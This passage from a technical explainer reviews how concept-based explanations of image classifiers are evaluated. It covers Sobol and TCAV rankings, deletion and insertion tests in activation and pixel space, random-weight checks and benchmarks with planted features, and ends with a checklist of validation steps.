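Here $M_i$ is the multiplier for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of multipliers for all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance of the score when only $M_i$ changes, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers. The denominator is the variance of the score when all the multipliers change. An index of 0 means that changing the concept did not affect the score at any setting of the others.

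Averaging over many settings lets the index detect interactions. Suppose a network treats stripes as evidence for a zebra if the picture also contains a horse's body, and as evidence against it otherwise:

$$Y = M_{\text{stripes}} \times (M_{\text{body}} - 0.5).$$

| | No body | Full body |
|---|---|---|
| No stripes | 0 | 0 |
| Full stripes | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Stripes have no effect when averaged over all amounts of body. A first-order Sobol index measures only this average effect, so it is 0 for stripes and 0.75 for the body. The remaining 0.25 comes from the interaction between the two.

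When the body's multiplier is fixed, the variance of the score is $(M_{\text{body}} - 0.5)^2 / 12$, which averages 1/144. Dividing this average by the overall variance of 1/36 gives stripes a total index of 0.25. The body's total index is 1. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

The index has no sign, so it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. For example, just before a linear final layer, where the score is a sum of separate contributions, two concepts that contribute 3 and −3 each get an index of 0.5. The random multipliers can also produce unrealistic combinations, such as a horse's head at full strength with almost no body, and the network's response to these may not matter for real photographs.

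Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol and TCAV rankings on a version of ResNet50 with 100,000 random ImageNet images, repeating the comparison with five random seeds. They removed concepts in order of importance and, in a second test, added them in the same order. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. It also did so when they found the concept vectors with PCA or either of two other methods instead of NMF.

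This is strong evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing a concept better than TCAV scores do. The test suits Sobol indices, though, because CRAFT computes them by shrinking the amounts of the concepts, and the test sets those amounts to zero. TCAV instead measures the response to a small increase.

### Deletion in activation space

Fel and colleagues test a concept by changing the activations rather than the picture. They set the amount of the concept to zero and run the rest of the network. This removes one direction precisely, and no part of the picture has to be filled in. But it doesn't test whether the concept's name is right. If a vector called "wheel" also carries information about asphalt, deleting it removes both.

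A deletion test's result also depends on the activations the test starts from. If a test deletes concepts from activations reconstructed from those concepts, any information the concepts miss is lost before the first deletion. Bhusal and colleagues score deletion by the area over the accuracy curve, so a poor reconstruction can make an explanation look faithful. For the class "Train", the network is 40% accurate on CRAFT's reconstructed activations. A curve that starts there and never rises scores at least 0.6, even if deleting concepts has no further effect. Subtracting the concept from the original activations avoids this problem.

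Bhusal and colleagues compared ICE, CRAFT and their own method, FACE, on ResNet-34. They used 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes and extracted 25 concepts per class:

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Change in the predictions (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Deletion score (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
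| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |

ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately but changed the predictions most, so a small reconstruction error is poor evidence that a set of concepts is faithful. FACE has an advantage here because it penalizes changed predictions, but a very strong penalty lowered its deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet.

FACE's lead over CRAFT in deletion nearly disappeared on a set of celebrity photographs with four classes (0.635 against 0.604, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for CRAFT). The small number of classes may compress the scores. With every concept removed, the network predicts the same class for every image and is still right about a quarter of the time, so a score much above 0.75 is hard to reach.

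### Deletion in pixels

Covering a concept in the photograph tests the whole network and ties the result to something people can see. It also brings back the fill artefacts described earlier, and the result depends on how well the method locates the concept. The main studies differ in design:

| Method tested | Images | Order of removal | Area removed for each concept | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
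| ACE | 1,000 from 100 classes | TCAV score for the class | All segments closest to the concept | Random and reverse order |
| MCD | Ten classes | Contribution in each image | Positions where the concept is strongest | ACE and other grouping methods |
| HU-MCD | 500 from ten classes | Contribution in each image | SAM segments assigned to the concept | ACE and MCD |
| ABC | 5,000 from ten classes | Importance of each concept | Top 5% of the concept's map | CRAFT |

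In ACE's test, Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the top five concepts caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Removing concepts in random or reverse order is a useful control, because covering enough of any picture will change the prediction, but it doesn't control for the area removed. If the top five concepts cover half of a picture and five random ones cover a tenth, removing the random five will cause fewer errors even if the network relies on all of them equally.

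*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* plots accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and accuracy fell faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD. The comparison with ACE is uneven because HU-MCD and MCD rank concepts separately for each image, while ACE has one ranking per class. In a basketball photograph where the ball matters more than the jerseys, HU-MCD can remove the ball first, but ACE has to start with the jerseys if they rank higher for the class. Some of HU-MCD's lead over ACE may therefore come from its ranking rather than its segments. The test also left out concepts present in fewer than 75% of the images, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

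Bianchi and colleagues removed the same share of the image for each concept by setting the top 5% of its map to zero. They removed the concepts cumulatively in one test and individually in another. ABC and CRAFT had similar curves in both tests, but removing ABC's most important concept caused a larger drop than removing CRAFT's. The researchers suggest that ABC's top concept covers its pattern more distinctly.

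Removing a fixed share of the image prevents a method from doing better just by removing more, but it suits some concepts poorly. A concept that fills half of the image loses only a tenth of its area, and the test removes 5% of the pixels even when the concept is absent. Each method also supplied its own maps and importance scores. The larger first drop could come from any of these, so it is weak evidence that ABC's crops yield better concepts.

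### One large concept against three small ones

Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method can get the steepest possible curve by putting the whole object into one concept. Suppose a dog fills 30% of each picture, and its head, body and legs fill 10% each. One method returns the whole dog as a single concept and another returns the three parts:

| Concepts removed | Accuracy with one dog concept | Accuracy with three part concepts |
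|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | – | 40% |
| 3 | – | 10% |

After one removal, the whole-dog method seems far better (10% against 80%), but a user learns no more from its concept than from an ordinary heatmap.

When accuracy is plotted against the share of pixels removed, both curves end at 10% accuracy with 30% of the pixels gone. The whole-dog method has no measurements in between, so a straight line joins its two points. With 10% of the pixels gone, that line gives an accuracy of 70%, while the measured accuracy for the part concepts is 80%. Averaged over the whole range, accuracy is 55% for the whole dog and 58% for the parts. The lower average makes the whole-dog method still look slightly better, even though it is less informative.

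Vielhaben and colleagues therefore looked at the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. They filled the removed areas by inpainting and gave each version of MCD, including the one with PCA, enough concepts to reach the same completeness score. With PCA and with orthogonal MCD, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed, which suggests that this concept contained everything relevant. Of the remaining methods, standard MCD had the steepest curve, ahead of ACE and MCD with K-means.

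The comparison would be fairer if every method used the same number of concepts and reported the area of each one. Covering random regions of the same size and shape would also show how much of the fall comes from losing any part of the image.

### Insertion and overlapping evidence

Insertion starts with nothing and adds concepts in order of importance. It tests whether a concept is sufficient for the prediction, whereas deletion tests whether it is necessary. These can differ a great deal. Suppose two networks recognise police vans by their lettering and lights. The first needs only one of the two, and the second needs both:

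| Visible | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lettering only | 10 | 0 |
| Lights only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the first network, removing one concept at a time never lowers the score, so a user would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither concept. In the second, inserting either concept alone leaves the score unchanged. Running both tests, and also removing concepts in pairs, would show what each network does.

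Insertion in pixels starts from a fully covered picture, which is unlike anything the network saw in training. Vielhaben and colleagues omitted the insertion test because it is hard to fill almost a whole picture realistically. In HU-MCD's insertion test, ACE did barely better than a random order, and HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller than in deletion. Ghorbani and colleagues had more success with insertion on their own 1,000 images, where the top five concepts restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level.

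In a related experiment, which produced the pasted images of basketball jerseys, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images for each class by placing examples of its four most important concepts at random on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. For many classes, local patterns are enough for the network to recognize the class, and their arrangement hardly matters. Where the network failed, it may need the object's overall shape, or the blank background may have caused the errors.

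### Networks with random weights

Extraction methods group recurring patterns in photographs, so they might return convincing concepts even from an untrained network. To test this, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights. For the class "chain saw", the concepts were very different from the trained network's and mostly grouped crops by colour.

The result is reassuring, but they showed only one class and compared the concepts by eye. The check is also easy to pass, because a method that returned only irrelevant concepts, such as the asphalt under police vans, would still give different results for a trained network and a random one.

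Comparing the groups of regions with those from a random network might be more revealing for methods that use SAM. SAM draws the same neat outlines whatever network the user is explaining, so a group of unrelated objects could look more meaningful than it is. A user could count how many regions each group shares with the most similar group from the random network.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same idea to the tests themselves. It includes SAEs with random weights, an SAE whose concept vectors are in the wrong order, and a perfect SAE built from the known answers. A reliable test should rank the perfect SAE highest and the broken ones lowest.

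### Planted features with known answers

No one knows every pattern that a network trained on photographs uses. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by generating the images themselves. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early example, with synthetic images in which the concepts and their importance were known.

A more recent dataset, in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), has 16 abstract patterns with random positions and sizes. Six rules, two for each of three classes, determine the label, and each rule involves eight of the patterns. *CENDRe* (2026) uses planted patterns to test extraction from time series such as machine vibrations. It trains several networks on each dataset and separately scores whether the extracted concepts match the planted patterns and whether the patterns that determine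 the class get the highest importance.

*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) warns that planted patterns are only a stand-in for the truth about which concepts a network uses, because an accurate network must use some of them but not necessarily all. Suppose one class always contains a circle and a square, and the other a circle and a triangle. A network can classify every image by checking for the triangle alone. A method that correctly ranked the square as unimportant to that network would lose points in the benchmark. With synthetic images, researchers can test whether the network uses the square by generating the same image without it, which leaves no gap to fill where the square was.

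*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of intervention to test importance scores for concepts that a user has already labelled. A simulator generated small images from a known set of causes. Only 15 of 100 candidate concepts influenced the networks' activations, but some of the others were correlated with those 15. When the researchers raised this correlation from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear classifiers gave to irrelevant concepts increased 8- to 12-fold.

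The researchers' method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class label. If several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest. The importance it assigned to irrelevant concepts rose by at most 20%. At the last hidden layer, ICON's average error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the class score, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

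They then pasted the outline of a microscope lens into skin cancer photographs. A network that had never seen the lens in training can't have learned to rely on it, so its importance near the output should be zero. The researchers examined this network with nine sets of images in which the lens appeared more and more often with melanoma:

| Method | Importance given to the lens near the output |
|---|---|
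| ICON | Below 1% in all nine sets |
| Linear classifier | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation |
| Two kinds of concept vector | High throughout |

The early layers responded to the lens because it was visible in the images, but the network filtered it out before the output. In networks trained with the lens in up to 90% of melanoma images, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a network may not use a concept that can be detected in one of its layers. Using ICON requires knowing which images contain each concept, which a CRAFT user could get from the concept amounts. But if two concepts nearly always appear together and the network uses the weaker one, ICON could identify the wrong one as the concept the network uses.

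Tests with known features also show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fit activations well without recovering the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known feature vectors, with about 20 active at a time. Three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the vectors. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, but only when every feature was equally common.

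Benchmarks with realistic images are still scarce. Klotz and colleagues note that collages of separate objects lack the visual richness needed to test large SAEs. A dataset of generated bird images with one property swapped at a time is more realistic, but it was designed for concept bottleneck models.

### A minimum set of checks

Before saying that a network uses a concept, a user should run at least these checks, on images that played no part in the extraction:

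1. Rebuild the activations from all the concepts and compare the predictions with the originals. If many predictions change, the list is missing something that the network needs.
2. Subtract the concept from the original activations and record the change in the class score for each image, including its sign. Do the same with 100 random directions, subtracting a vector of the same length each time. The concept should have a larger effect than at least 95 of them.
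3. Cover the concept in the photographs with two different fills. Then cover a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in each picture. Covering the concept should change the score more with both fills.
4. If the concept seems to have no effect, remove it together with others that might provide the same evidence, and try inserting it alone.
5. Extract the concepts again with a new random seed, and once more from a network with random weights. The concept should return in the first case but not in the second.

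A concept that passes the second check but fails the third needs a more careful description. The later layers use its direction, but the pattern people see in the example regions may not be what activates it. If covering the region changes the score but subtracting the concept doesn't, the network uses something in that region that the concept vector doesn't represent.
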